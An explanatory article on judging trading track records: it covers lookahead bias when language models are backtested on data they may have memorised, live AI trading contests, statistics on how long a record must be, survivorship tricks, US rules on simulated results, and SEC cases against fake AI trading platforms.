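A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it produces one. Gao and colleagues read off the probabilities of the three answers and defined the Lookahead Propensity, or LAP:

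LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model predicts a direction without any news, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown".

The clearest example is Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose about 318 percent the next day. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model put the probability of "up" at 0.9999. If a backtest gives the model the loan headline and counts "good" as a correct forecast, nobody can tell whether that answer came from the headline or from later articles about the surge.

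LAP was at least 0.95 for about 23 percent of the company-days and practically zero for 42 percent. Its average was highest in 2020, at 0.88, when the press covered share prices heavily. It was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024, which was after the cutoff.

A high LAP does not prove that the memory is accurate or that it affects the rating of a headline. Gao and colleagues tested the two separately. For accuracy, they used P(up) − P(down), which shows the direction of the recall. It predicted next-day returns, but only on company-days in the upper half of LAP. For the effect on ratings, they fitted this regression:

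return = company effect + date effect + φ × signal + η × LAP + δ × (signal × LAP) + error

The signal is 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The company and date effects remove each company's average return and each day's market move. The interaction coefficient, δ, measures whether the signal predicts returns better where recall is stronger. If the ratings came from the headlines alone, δ should be about zero.

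With the signal alone in the regression, each step from bad to neutral or from neutral to good went with a 0.21 percent higher return the next day. In the full regression, each step went with a 0.14 percent higher return where the model recalled nothing (φ = 0.141) and a 0.30 percent higher return where its recall was complete (φ + δ, where δ = 0.162 with a t-ratio of 3.64). An increase of one standard deviation in LAP, about 0.41, added 0.067 percentage points per step, roughly a third of the original 0.21.

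On 7,568 headlines from 2024, the interaction was no longer significant. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because LAP was practically zero on every day of 2024 and so barely varied. The fall in LAP to almost zero is much better evidence that it measures memory. The interaction before the cutoff could also have a cause other than memory. Days with heavy press coverage probably have both a high LAP and large price moves, so a headline on such a day may be more informative even to a reader with no memory of what followed.

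The ratings still predicted returns in 2024. Each step corresponded to a 0.44 percent difference in returns, about twice the difference before the cutoff. Memory was therefore not the only source of the model's success. Gao and colleagues recommend measuring recall for each task instead of discarding such forecasts. When they used transcripts of company earnings calls to predict investment spending, a one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the signal by only 12 percent.

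The full test needs the probabilities of the answers, which a chat window does not show. A buyer can still try a crude version by turning off the chatbot's web search and asking whether a share rose or fell on dates in the seller's test period. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio entirely from a language model's memory of past returns and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts.

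### Testing only after the cutoff

The simplest remedy is to score only forecasts for dates after the model's training cutoff. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading programs built on language models, cites the study *Profit Mirage*, in which such programs' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent after the cutoff. Memory of the training data may not explain the whole drop, since the strategies that banks sell, which used no language model, also lost about three-quarters of their Sharpe ratio after launch.

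According to the same survey, the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the cutoff dates their makers stated. *FinCutBench* (2026) looks for the real cutoff by asking questions about financial facts from each month and finding where accuracy starts to fall. A test that begins after the stated date is still valid if the knowledge ended earlier, but it leaves out months of usable data.

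Few months of data fall after a model's training cutoff. GPT-5.6 Luna has a stated cutoff of February 2026, so by late November a tester had nine months of clean data. A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over nine months has a standard error of about 1.15, so a worthless method has almost a one in five chance of showing a ratio of 1 or more. Each new model needs a new test period after its own cutoff. A tester can also still leak future information into the test, for example by pairing an evening headline with that afternoon's closing price.

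### Hiding names and dates

A tester can use a longer history by replacing company names and dates with codes. But this also removes legitimate information, such as what the company makes, and the model may still recognize the company. If "Company 17" replaced the name in the Kodak headline, the headline would still describe a loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients, and few companies fit that description.

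Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked models for past values of economic and financial series and often got the exact figures for dates before the models' training cutoff. Gao and colleagues report that neither masking identities nor telling the models to respect a historical date prevented the recall. A model told to ignore the future still has the information, and a tester can't verify that it is behaving as if it didn't.

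*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* tests only models released after its test data ended, so the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The study therefore hides the companies' identities, and it measures the problem by checking how often the models can still name them.

### Models trained on dated text

A model cannot have memorized facts that were not in its training text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DATEDGPT*, 2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages collected up to that year. They also wrote each model's practice questions using only that year's documents, because ready-made questions might contain later facts.

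Each model rated the headlines from the year after its training cutoff, 61,290 in all. A portfolio rebuilt daily, which bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news, had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the latest model rated all the headlines, including those from years its training covered, the ratio was 3.65. Knowledge of later years therefore raised the ratio by about 14 percent.

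Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" that sounds much larger. They subtracted the properly dated model's ratings from the latest model's, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in this difference went with a 0.264 percent higher next-day return. That figure may overstate the effect of memory, because two models with equally good judgment would still disagree on some headlines, and the second model's rating would add information even if neither had been trained on later data.

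The ratio of 3.20 shows that text can carry a real signal, but trading costs would make that ratio hard to achieve. The portfolio gained about 0.73 percent a day. If opening and closing a position costs 0.2 percent, trading both the bought half and the short half would reduce that daily gain by 0.4 percentage points.

Training one of these models takes about 2,000 hours on an A100, a high-end chip. A university can afford that, but the models have only 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 70 billion in Llama-3.3-70B, and Yan and colleagues do not intend them to replace the leading commercial models. A clean backtest of a small model shows little about the chatbot a seller uses, and only the company that makes that chatbot can retrain it on older text.

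Training on later data does not always make a backtest look better. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) examined forecasting models that learn from histories of returns instead of text. In one training setup, versions trained on later data generally forecast less accurately, and results in the other setups were more mixed. Such models learn general patterns in numbers, and patterns from a later period can fail to hold in an earlier one.

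### Subtracting the memory

FINCAD, which Li, Wang and Ma (2026) describe in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leaves the model unchanged and alters how it chooses words. It runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains the share, the date and the price data. The other contains the share and the date but no data, with an instruction designed to bring out whatever the model remembers. FINCAD then combines the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word:

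adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the run with data scores "buy" 1 point above "sell", which gives "buy" a 73 percent chance. The memory run scores "buy" 2.5 points above "sell". With α = 0.5, the adjusted gap is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.25, and the chance of "buy" falls to 56 percent.

The strength α varies by share and date. FINCAD sets it high when the model is much more confident about a share on one date than it usually is, which suggests a specific memory. Equal optimism about Nvidia on every date probably reflects a general view of the company, and FINCAD adjusts for it very little.

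In a backtest from 2010 to 2020, a trading program based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B model turned $100,000 into $1.09 million by trading Nvidia shares. With FINCAD, it made only $237,000 in total. FINCAD reduced final balances by an average of 45 percent across five very well-known shares, but barely changed them in 2025, after the cutoff. For Phi-4, the average reduction was 19 percent before the cutoff and zero after it. Even without FINCAD, the Qwen program ended with less than the $1.38 million that holding Nvidia shares would have produced.

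Lower returns alone don't prove that the method removes memory, since anything that makes a model trade worse would also lower them. Li and colleagues therefore tested the models' general ability. Four of five models lost less than two percentage points on average across standard tests, but one lost 21 points on school mathematics. Li and colleagues also ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios in 2010 to 2020 and in 2025. The rank correlation between the two periods was 0.78 without a remedy and 0.85 with FINCAD. Hiding names lowered it to 0.55, and instructing the models not to look ahead lowered it to 0.48. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only eleven models and one later year.

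FINCAD removes memory only partially, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it on fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and it needs the model's scores for possible next words, which many commercial services do not fully provide. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, instead train two small helper models, one on the material to forget and one on the material to keep, and adjust the large model's scores by the difference between the helpers' scores. This greatly reduced one model's recall of company takeovers, but it can go wrong when the helpers favor a different answer format, such as a ticker symbol where the large model is about to write a company name.

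### Ten models trading disguised Chinese shares

Hiding identities works better when the data contain only numbers. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index, with codes replacing the companies' names and the dates. The models traded from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026 using prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them, but no news.

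To test the masking, the researchers gave the same masked data to ten models and asked them to identify the share and the date. The best model's first guess at the share was right in at most 3 percent of cases. The check was necessary because most of the test period fell before the cutoff of at least one model, StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash, which the researchers studied most closely.

Five models beat the index. The researchers then separated each model's return into three parts: the general market return, the extra return associated with nine traits (such as recent price rises or high volatility), and the remaining gain or loss from picking particular shares. They estimated the market and trait returns for each day with a regression across all the shares. A model that held volatile shares when volatile shares did well therefore got no credit for picking shares on that basis.

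| Model | Total return | From market and style | From stock picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +71.0% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +51.8% | −14.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +58.0% | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +51.6% | +0.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +56.0% | −7.4% |
| *CSI 300 index* | +36.9% | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +47.0% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +61.9% | −38.5% |
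| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +61.6% | −43.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +67.0% | −61.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +54.1% | −77.8% |

The columns do not add up exactly because the total return is the median of several runs, while the other two columns are averages. The median and average differ widely for GPT-5.5. Its runs earned 36.9 percent on average, the same as the index, so whether it counts as a winner depends on which of the two is used.

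Claude Opus 4.7 was the only language model that did not lose money by picking shares, and it gained just 0.2 percent that way over more than two years. The models that did worst also traded the most. Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional machine-learning models under the same rules. The best of these returned 86.6 percent, slightly more than the best language model, with smaller swings.

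Hiding real names and dates changed the reasons Step-3.5-Flash gave more than it changed the results. With real names, its reasons for buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai included the description "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices. With codes, its reasons covered only price trends and volatility. Its median return over ten shorter test periods was −2.1 percent with real names and dates and −1.8 percent without them.

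### What newer models did in late 2026

The models in the Chinese test date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, while Wang's November 2026 study includes some newer ones. Wang had six models choose each week among 56 large US companies in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2 January to 11 November 2026. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. Wang describes the commercial models as mid-size, so the results do not cover the strongest ones.

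In 2026 a fund that follows the S&P 500 returned 12.1 percent. With identities hidden, the models averaged between −0.6 and 8.1 percent, trailing the fund largely because they kept much of their money in cash. Wang also calculated each run's alpha, the return after accounting for the market and three styles (company size, growth and momentum). None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. In a single run of about a year, only a very large alpha, around 14 percent a year, would be detectable. The average alpha is more informative, at −2.3 percent a year with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1.

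As a further check, Wang replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day. If the models had no skill, their actual trades would rank at the 50th percentile among the random ones on average, but they ranked at the 54th.

The models tended to buy shares with good news, but the news did not measurably improve their returns. When Wang removed all headlines from the prompts of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, their returns changed by an average of −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Gao and colleagues found that headlines from 2024 did predict returns, but they measured returns on the very next day and did not limit their sample to the largest companies. Wang's models traded only very large companies, decided once a week and bought at the next morning's opening price. By the time they bought, the price probably already reflected the news.

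### Live contests between models

In a contest on live markets, a model cannot recall the prices from its training text, because they do not exist yet. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. From 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro with $5,445, Grok with $4,208 and GPT-5 with $4,126. Together, the six lost about 30 percent of their money.

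Nof1 then held four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and a Qwen model made 1,418. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. A promoter could therefore advertise a winning model from any of the 11, including to sell a fraudulent "AI trading" scheme.

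In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong started a contest in which ten models traded mainly currencies with $100,000 each. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reported six-week results ranging from a gain of 9.9 percent for Qwen3.5 Plus to a loss of 15.1 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. The school warns that six weeks of trading does not measure long-term ability.

Luck could easily produce a spread of that size. Among ten traders with no skill, the gap between the best and the worst is on average about 3.1 standard deviations of their returns. A 25-point gap is therefore typical if their six-week returns have a standard deviation of about 8 percent. That is a volatility of about 24 percent a year, which is ordinary for someone trading currencies with borrowed money.

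Rerunning a model on the same prices is another way to measure luck. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model over the same period that differed only in the random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If those differences follow a bell curve, the first and last of six identical models, each run once, would typically finish about 12 points apart. A live contest usually runs each model once, and nobody can repeat the run because those market days are over. Seasons are also hard to compare because developers have often replaced the models by the next season.

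The organizers may also have their own interests, since Nof1 is building a system that lets private investors create AI trading programs. Its founder, Jay Azhang, says the models need elaborate supporting software to have a chance, and does not claim that they can already trade by themselves.

Language models that do poorly in markets may still forecast other events well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The ten best forecasting programs finished only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, after trailing by 20 points in the spring of 2025. Unlike market prices, most events don't have thousands of traders competing to remove whatever is predictable about them.

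Public contests may also miss the best trading programs. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that the models in these contests lack the private research and fast trading systems of a large hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has not yet seen a language-model trading program with a lasting edge. He expects that when one appears, "you will not hear about it for a while", because its owners will earn more by trading with it than by publishing the results.

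## Judging a track record

Bailey and colleagues describe how an investment manager with no skill can build a perfect record on live prices. Suppose the manager emails a forecast for next month's market to 102,400 people, telling half that prices will rise and the other half that they will fall. A month later the manager drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats this with the remaining 51,200. After ten months 100 people are left, each of whom has received ten correct forecasts in a row.

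To each of the 100 people who received ten correct forecasts in a row, the record looks like strong evidence of skill, because random guessing has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it. They don't know that the other 102,300 people each received at least one wrong forecast. Checking for overfitting or leaked data would not reveal the problem, because the manager sent every forecast before the prices existed.

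To end with *x* believers after *n* months, the manager needs 2ⁿ × *x* addresses and sends 2*x* × (2ⁿ − 1) emails. Here that is 204,600 emails, which cost about $205 at a tenth of a cent each. Bailey and colleagues advise investors to demand a run of correct forecasts so long that the scheme would lose money. If each believer is worth $10,000 to the manager, the run must be 23 forecasts long, because the emails would then cost about $16,800 per believer. But an honest forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time would get 23 in a row only about once in 127,000 attempts, so this test would reject nearly everyone with real skill.

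Bailey and colleagues add that a mediocre forecaster can run the scheme with a smaller list. One who is right 70 percent of the time could send the real forecast to 70 percent of the list and the opposite to the rest. The forecaster would then typically need about 45,000 addresses, instead of 102,400, to end with 100 believers. An investor can defeat both versions by counting only forecasts that the manager publishes in one place for everyone to see.

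### Deleted posts, closed funds and new gurus

On social media, a forecaster can improve their apparent track record by deleting wrong calls. Someone who posts 100 calls, gets 50 right and later deletes 40 of the wrong ones is left with 50 correct calls out of 60, or 83 percent. Web archives and other users' screenshots sometimes preserve the deleted posts. Someone checking the record can also look for gaps in the posting dates, especially after large price moves. A forecaster can also mislead without deleting anything, by running many anonymous accounts that make different calls and promoting only the one that did best.

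Fund companies can produce this effect without meaning to deceive anyone. Bailey and colleagues say that large mutual fund groups typically close their poor funds and replace them, and they compare the effect to hiding failed experiments. Suppose a company runs ten funds with no skill, whose yearly results typically differ from the market's by 5 percentage points. After three years it closes the worst five. The other five will have beaten the market by an average of about 2.1 points a year, and an investor who looks only at funds still on sale would think the company was good at picking shares.

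The press selects gurus in a similar way. Suppose that each year 1,000 commentators each have a 5 percent chance of predicting a crash, whatever the state of the market. When a crash comes, about 50 of them will have predicted it, and journalists will interview some of them as people who saw it coming. That correct call made them known, so it can't be used to test their skill. The test should start with their first forecast after they became famous.

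### How long a record has to be

Even a complete record can be too short. As with a backtest, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero, and a strategy with a ratio of 1 needs about four years.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, turned this into a test that also allows for lopsided returns. They call the result the minimum track record length:

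MinTRL = 1 + [1 − *s* × *SR* + (*k* − 1)/4 × *SR*²] × (*Z* / (*SR* − *SR*\*))²

*SR* is the measured Sharpe ratio per month (or per day, if the returns are daily), and *SR*\* is the ratio to beat. The skewness and kurtosis of the returns are *s* and *k*. *Z* is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence, and the result is in months (or days).

For example, a yearly ratio of 1 is 0.289 a month. If the returns follow a bell curve, *s* is 0 and *k* is 3, so the square bracket is 1.042. The last term is (1.645 / 0.289)², or 32.5, and the result is 1 + 1.042 × 32.5, about 35 months. With a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, the bracket rises to 1.307 and the result to about 43 months. The table gives López de Prado's figures for monthly returns, in years.

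| Measured yearly ratio | To beat 0, bell curve | To beat 0, skewed | To beat 0.5, bell curve | To beat 0.5, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 12.3 | | |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 11.4 | 14.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The first column shows 2.9 years rather than four for a ratio of 1 because 95 percent confidence requires 1.645 standard errors, not two. The columns for beating 0.5 are more useful for choosing between a forecaster and an index fund, since holding US shares has produced a ratio of nearly 0.4 since 1871.

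The track record needed to tell two Sharpe ratios apart grows very quickly as the ratios get closer. López de Prado applied the formula to indexes of 32 hedge fund styles, using monthly returns from 2000 to 2011, and only nine had a ratio reliably above 0.5. Funds that invested in Latin America had a measured ratio of 0.60, and it would take 323 years to show that their true ratio was above 0.5. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) describes a method with twice the Sharpe ratio of a standard way of choosing a portfolio and four times that of dividing money equally. The method would still need a 117-year record to show that it was better than the standard one, and a 52-year record to show that it was better than equal division.

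The shape of the returns also affects how long a track record must be. Two of the hedge fund styles had almost the same ratio, 0.88 for convertible arbitrage (trading bonds that can be exchanged for shares) and 0.89 for emerging markets. But convertible arbitrage needed 7.3 years to show a ratio above zero, while emerging markets needed only 4.6, because convertible arbitrage had more lopsided returns and more extreme months. One weakness of the correction is that it uses the measured ratio, while a strict test for a worthless method would assume a true ratio of zero, which would make both shape terms equal zero. Skewness therefore makes a good ratio less precise, but by this approximation it hardly changes how often a worthless method produces one.

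A track record that meets the minimum length is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists two common mistakes: ignoring how often a test misses real skill, and reading a p-value as the chance that a method doesn't work. Suppose 1,000 people sell forecasts, of whom 50 have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and 950 have no skill. After 2.7 years, about 25 skilled sellers and 48 unskilled ones pass a test at 95 percent confidence, so only about a third of those who pass are skilled. After 6.2 years, 40 skilled sellers pass, but so do about 48 unskilled ones, so slightly fewer than half of those who pass are skilled.

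A record that a seller picked from several needs a stricter test still, as any undisclosed trials do.

### Small gains and a rare large loss

No formula can correct a track record for a loss that has not happened yet. A method might gain about 1 percent a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, in 98 months out of 100, and lose 49 percent in each of the other two. Its gains and losses average out to zero, so its true Sharpe ratio is also zero.

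Until the first large loss, the method has a yearly ratio of about 3.5 and its returns show no skewness, so it would meet the minimum track record length after just over five months. The method has a 48 percent chance of going three years without a large loss, so about half of the people who sell such a method would have an almost perfect three-year record. An investor who put in $10,000 would have about $16,100 after four good years, and $8,200 if the first large loss came the next month.

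An exchange-traded note called XIV behaved this way. It earned money as long as the US share market stayed calm, and it gained more than 180 percent in 2017. On 5 February 2018 the market fell sharply, and the note lost more than 90 percent of its value within hours. Its issuer, Credit Suisse, then closed it.

Some trading robots create the same pattern by doubling their bet after each loss. A robot that has 1,023 units and starts each round by betting one unit runs out after ten straight losses. If each bet has an even chance of winning, the robot gains one unit in 1,023 of every 1,024 rounds on average and loses everything in the other. Its seller can truthfully advertise that 99.9 percent of rounds make a profit. The robot has a 61 percent chance of surviving 500 rounds, which would earn it about 49 percent.

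A judge can look for this danger by asking what the method holds and what would happen to it in a market crash. A list of closed trades is not enough, because a seller can keep losing positions off it by leaving them open. Daily account values that include open positions are better evidence. They also give a slightly more precise ratio. According to López de Prado, showing that a ratio of 2 is above 1 takes 3.2 years of monthly returns or 2.7 years of daily returns.

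His hedge fund data also show why the highest ratio isn't always the best evidence. The mix of styles with the highest ratio, 2.83, needed 1.2 years to show a ratio above zero. A mix with a ratio of 2.45 needed only 0.7 years, because its returns were much less skewed.

### What happened when researchers graded public forecasters

The economist Alfred Cowles (1933) published the first large study of such records, *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*. It covered about 7,500 recommendations of individual shares that sixteen financial services made between January 1928 and July 1932. Anyone who followed them would have done 1.43 percent a year worse than the average share.

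Cowles also examined 24 publications that forecast the whole market over about the same period, which included the crash of 1929. He converted their advice into positions an investor could have held and compared the results with the average result of random forecasts. The publications did 4 percent a year worse than that average. Cowles drew cards to simulate forecasters who relied on luck alone. The best real records were little better, if at all, than the best simulated ones, and the worst were somewhat worse than chance would easily explain.

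Cowles's best-known case was William Peter Hamilton, editor of *The Wall Street Journal*, whose editorials had forecast the market from chart patterns for 26 years. Cowles classified the editorials as bullish, bearish or doubtful and calculated that an investor who followed them from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12 percent a year, compared with 15.5 percent from holding leading shares. Hamilton changed his opinion 90 times and was right 45 times.

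In 1998 Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar re-examined Hamilton's editorials and questioned this verdict. They found that his advice had done well after adjusting for risk, because it kept investors out of shares for part of the time. Both calculations can be correct, since Hamilton's followers earned less than shareholders but took less risk. Which result matters depends on whether the benchmark is the return or the Sharpe ratio, and a judge should choose one before looking at the record.

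A newer study, *Evaluation and ranking of market forecasters* by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, ranked 68 forecasters of the US share market using 6,627 public forecasts that CXO Advisory had collected and scored. Mathematical Investor's *Technical analysis in major brokerages and financial media* reports that 27 of the 68 relied substantially on charts. Those 27 had an average score of 44.1 percent, slightly below the average for all 68.

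The researchers gave specific forecasts more weight than vague ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a specific forecast counts twice as much as a vague one. Someone who gets six vague forecasts right and four specific ones wrong has a simple accuracy of 60 percent but a weighted score of 6 / (6 + 8), or 43 percent. CXO Advisory had already left out forecasts that were too vague to grade.

Mathematical Investor compares the 44.1 percent with the 50 percent expected from chance. That is a reasonable rough benchmark because CXO Advisory took the market's normal growth into account when it graded forecasts. If someone was bullish for the coming year and the index rose by only a few percent, CXO counted the forecast as wrong. For plain forecasts of "up" or "down", 50 percent would be too low a benchmark, since share prices rise more often than they fall over most periods.

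The result is strong enough to reject the claim that this group could forecast the market well, but it does not show that chart users are worse than a coin toss. If they were reliably wrong 56 percent of the time, an investor could profit by doing the opposite. Many of them also made similar forecasts at the same time, so one surprising rally could make most of them wrong together, and their thousands of forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Mathematical Investor adds that the scores are probably too high, because many unsuccessful chart users had left the business before anyone could grade them.

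### What each kind of proof shows

A seller may offer documents to prove that a record is real. Different kinds of documents can help establish different facts about the record, but none shows that the result came from skill.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of an account | Very little, since anyone can edit an image or use a practice account | Whether any trade took place |
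| Statement obtained directly from a broker | The trades in that account, with prices and dates | Whether the seller has other accounts |
| Audit by an independent accountant | That the reported assets and results match the underlying records | Whether the seller closed other funds, and how much was luck |
| Timestamp on a forecast | That the text existed by that date | Whether the seller also published the opposite forecast |
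| Filing with a regulator | That someone submitted a form | Whether the contents are true |

A seller can run a version of the mailing scheme with genuine broker statements. Suppose the seller opens 32 accounts with $1,000 each and uses borrowed money to bet everything on the next large market move, up in half of the accounts and down in the other half. Sixteen accounts double and 16 are wiped out. The seller repeats this with the surviving accounts, and after five rounds one account holds $32,000. The seller has the same total as at the start, minus trading costs, but now has an authentic statement showing a gain of 3,100 percent. Anyone judging the record should ask for a signed list of all the seller's accounts, although only the seller knows whether the list is complete.

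An audit is only as reliable as the auditor. Bernard Madoff's fund, which collapsed in 2008, was one of the largest frauds in history. His accountant signed off on the books for years and later admitted that he had not done proper audits. Madoff's firm also held its clients' assets itself, so no independent bank or broker could contradict the statements it sent them.

Every email in the mailing scheme has a correct timestamp, so timestamps are useful only if the forecaster can't publish contradictory forecasts elsewhere. The same applies to cryptographic commitments, which let someone fix a forecast in advance without revealing it.

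Regulatory filings are the weakest proof in the table apart from screenshots. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, charged 38 entities with posing as legitimate investment advisers by filing false forms. According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), they failed to provide records to support their filings. Some had connected to the filing system from internet addresses that investigators traced to other countries.

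### US rules on results that nobody earned

US regulators treat simulated results differently from actual ones. The SEC's marketing rule, adopted in December 2020 and mandatory since November 2022, covers advertisements by investment advisers who are registered with the SEC or required to be. Under the rule, hypothetical performance is any result that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved, including backtests, model portfolios and projected returns.

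An adviser may advertise such results only under three conditions. The adviser must have procedures to make sure the results are relevant to the intended audience's financial situation and goals. The advertisement must give that audience enough information to understand how the adviser calculated the results, and enough to understand their risks and limits. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said advisers generally could not meet the first condition in advertisements to the general public.

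Titan Global Capital Management was the first company the SEC charged under the rule, in August 2023. Titan had advertised an "annualized" return of 2,700 percent for a cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that the results of the strategy's first three weeks would continue for a whole year. A three-week gain of about 21 percent would produce that figure.

Rule 4.41 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission requires people who run funds that trade futures and similar contracts, or who give advice on trading them, to put a prominent warning next to simulated results. The warning must state that the results don't represent actual trading, that they may not reflect effects such as a shortage of buyers or sellers, and that simulated programs are "designed with the benefit of hindsight." A reader who finds this wording knows that the profits shown with it are simulated, even if the chart looks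 like an account history.

Neither rule makes a backtest reliable, because an adviser could meet every condition and still have picked the best of 1,000 versions. The marketing rule also doesn't cover many sellers, because US law generally does not treat someone who publishes the same advice for all readers as an investment adviser. Newsletters, signal channels and trading software may therefore carry backtests without the explanations an adviser would have to give, though fraud laws still apply.

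### AI trading that never took place

On 29 September 2026 the SEC sued two platforms that promised AI trading, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million and that, according to the SEC, no trading took place on either platform. TSAI Pro's customers, who rented "bots" that would supposedly trade for them, lost more than $2.5 million. No court has yet ruled on either case.

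The complaint against Cryptoaiml describes several kinds of false evidence. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports that the people behind the platform ran WhatsApp groups in which they posed as professionals at well-known firms, including the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities. They claimed that their AI signals had a "98% accuracy rate" and told some members that Citadel would bear up to 90 percent of their trading risk. Customers saw growing balances on a dashboard that the platform controlled, and other members of the chats, supposedly fellow investors, wrote about their own large gains.

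The platform also advertised two government filings as proof that the SEC had certified it. Its operators had submitted both within 14 days of setting up the company. One had a forged notarization and named an executive who, according to the SEC, does not seem to exist. When customers tried to withdraw their money, the platform told them their accounts were frozen and demanded further payments to unlock them. More than 300 people lost about $12.5 million between August 2024 and March 2025.

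The SEC has brought several similar cases. The SEC (2025) accused three supposed trading platforms and four investment clubs, some with "AI" in their names, of taking at least $14 million. In November 2026 it charged eight other entities in an alleged fraud of more than $37 million, according to EconoTimes' *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37 million crypto fraud*.

Arithmetic alone can expose some claims. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) describes a trader, Nathan Fuller, who allegedly guaranteed profits of more than 100 percent in as little as 21 days from AI trading bots. Doubling every 21 days would turn $1,000 into about $170 million in a year.

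Firms that manage real money can also make false claims about AI. The SEC (2024) charged Rimar Capital, its owner and a board member with misleading investors about its supposed use of AI to trade for clients, and they agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties. In such a case, a genuine broker statement could show real trades even though the claim about what produced them was false.

Customers of a real trading program can protect themselves against invented profits by keeping their money in their own account at an established broker, reached through its official website, and letting the program place trades but not withdraw funds. They can then check the program's earnings in the broker's records instead of relying on a dashboard the seller could falsify.

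## Running a forward test that outsiders can check

Brokerage records can show that a program's profits are real, but not whether skill produced them. A forward test gives better evidence of skill because it uses prices that did not exist when the forecaster finalized the method. The forecaster can still hide failures, change the rules or stop the test at a lucky moment, so outsiders need a way to check the whole test.

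### The steps in order

1. Freeze the method. The forecaster saves the program, its settings and its data sources, and stops changing them. If the method uses a language model, the record should include the exact version and the full instructions, since the model's maker may update it at any time. Any later change, even to fix an error, starts a new test from zero.
2. Write down what the forecasts will look like and how to score them. This covers the asset, horizon, price source, benchmark, number of forecasts and pass mark. Someone who forecasts probabilities could choose the Brier score here. The rules should also say what happens if a forecast is late or a share stops trading.
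3. Commit to the method and the rules in a public place where the forecaster can't edit them, and then to each forecast before its outcome is known.
4. Let time pass without adjusting anything.
5. Score every forecast by the written rules. A missing forecast counts as wrong.
6. Publish all the forecasts and scores, whatever the result, with the prices used, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

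### Proving later what the forecast was

A forecaster who wants to keep a forecast secret until its date has passed can publish a hash of it now and the text later. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure, called a cryptographic hash function, computes from any text. The function SHA-256, for example, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. Once the text is published, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the earlier hash.

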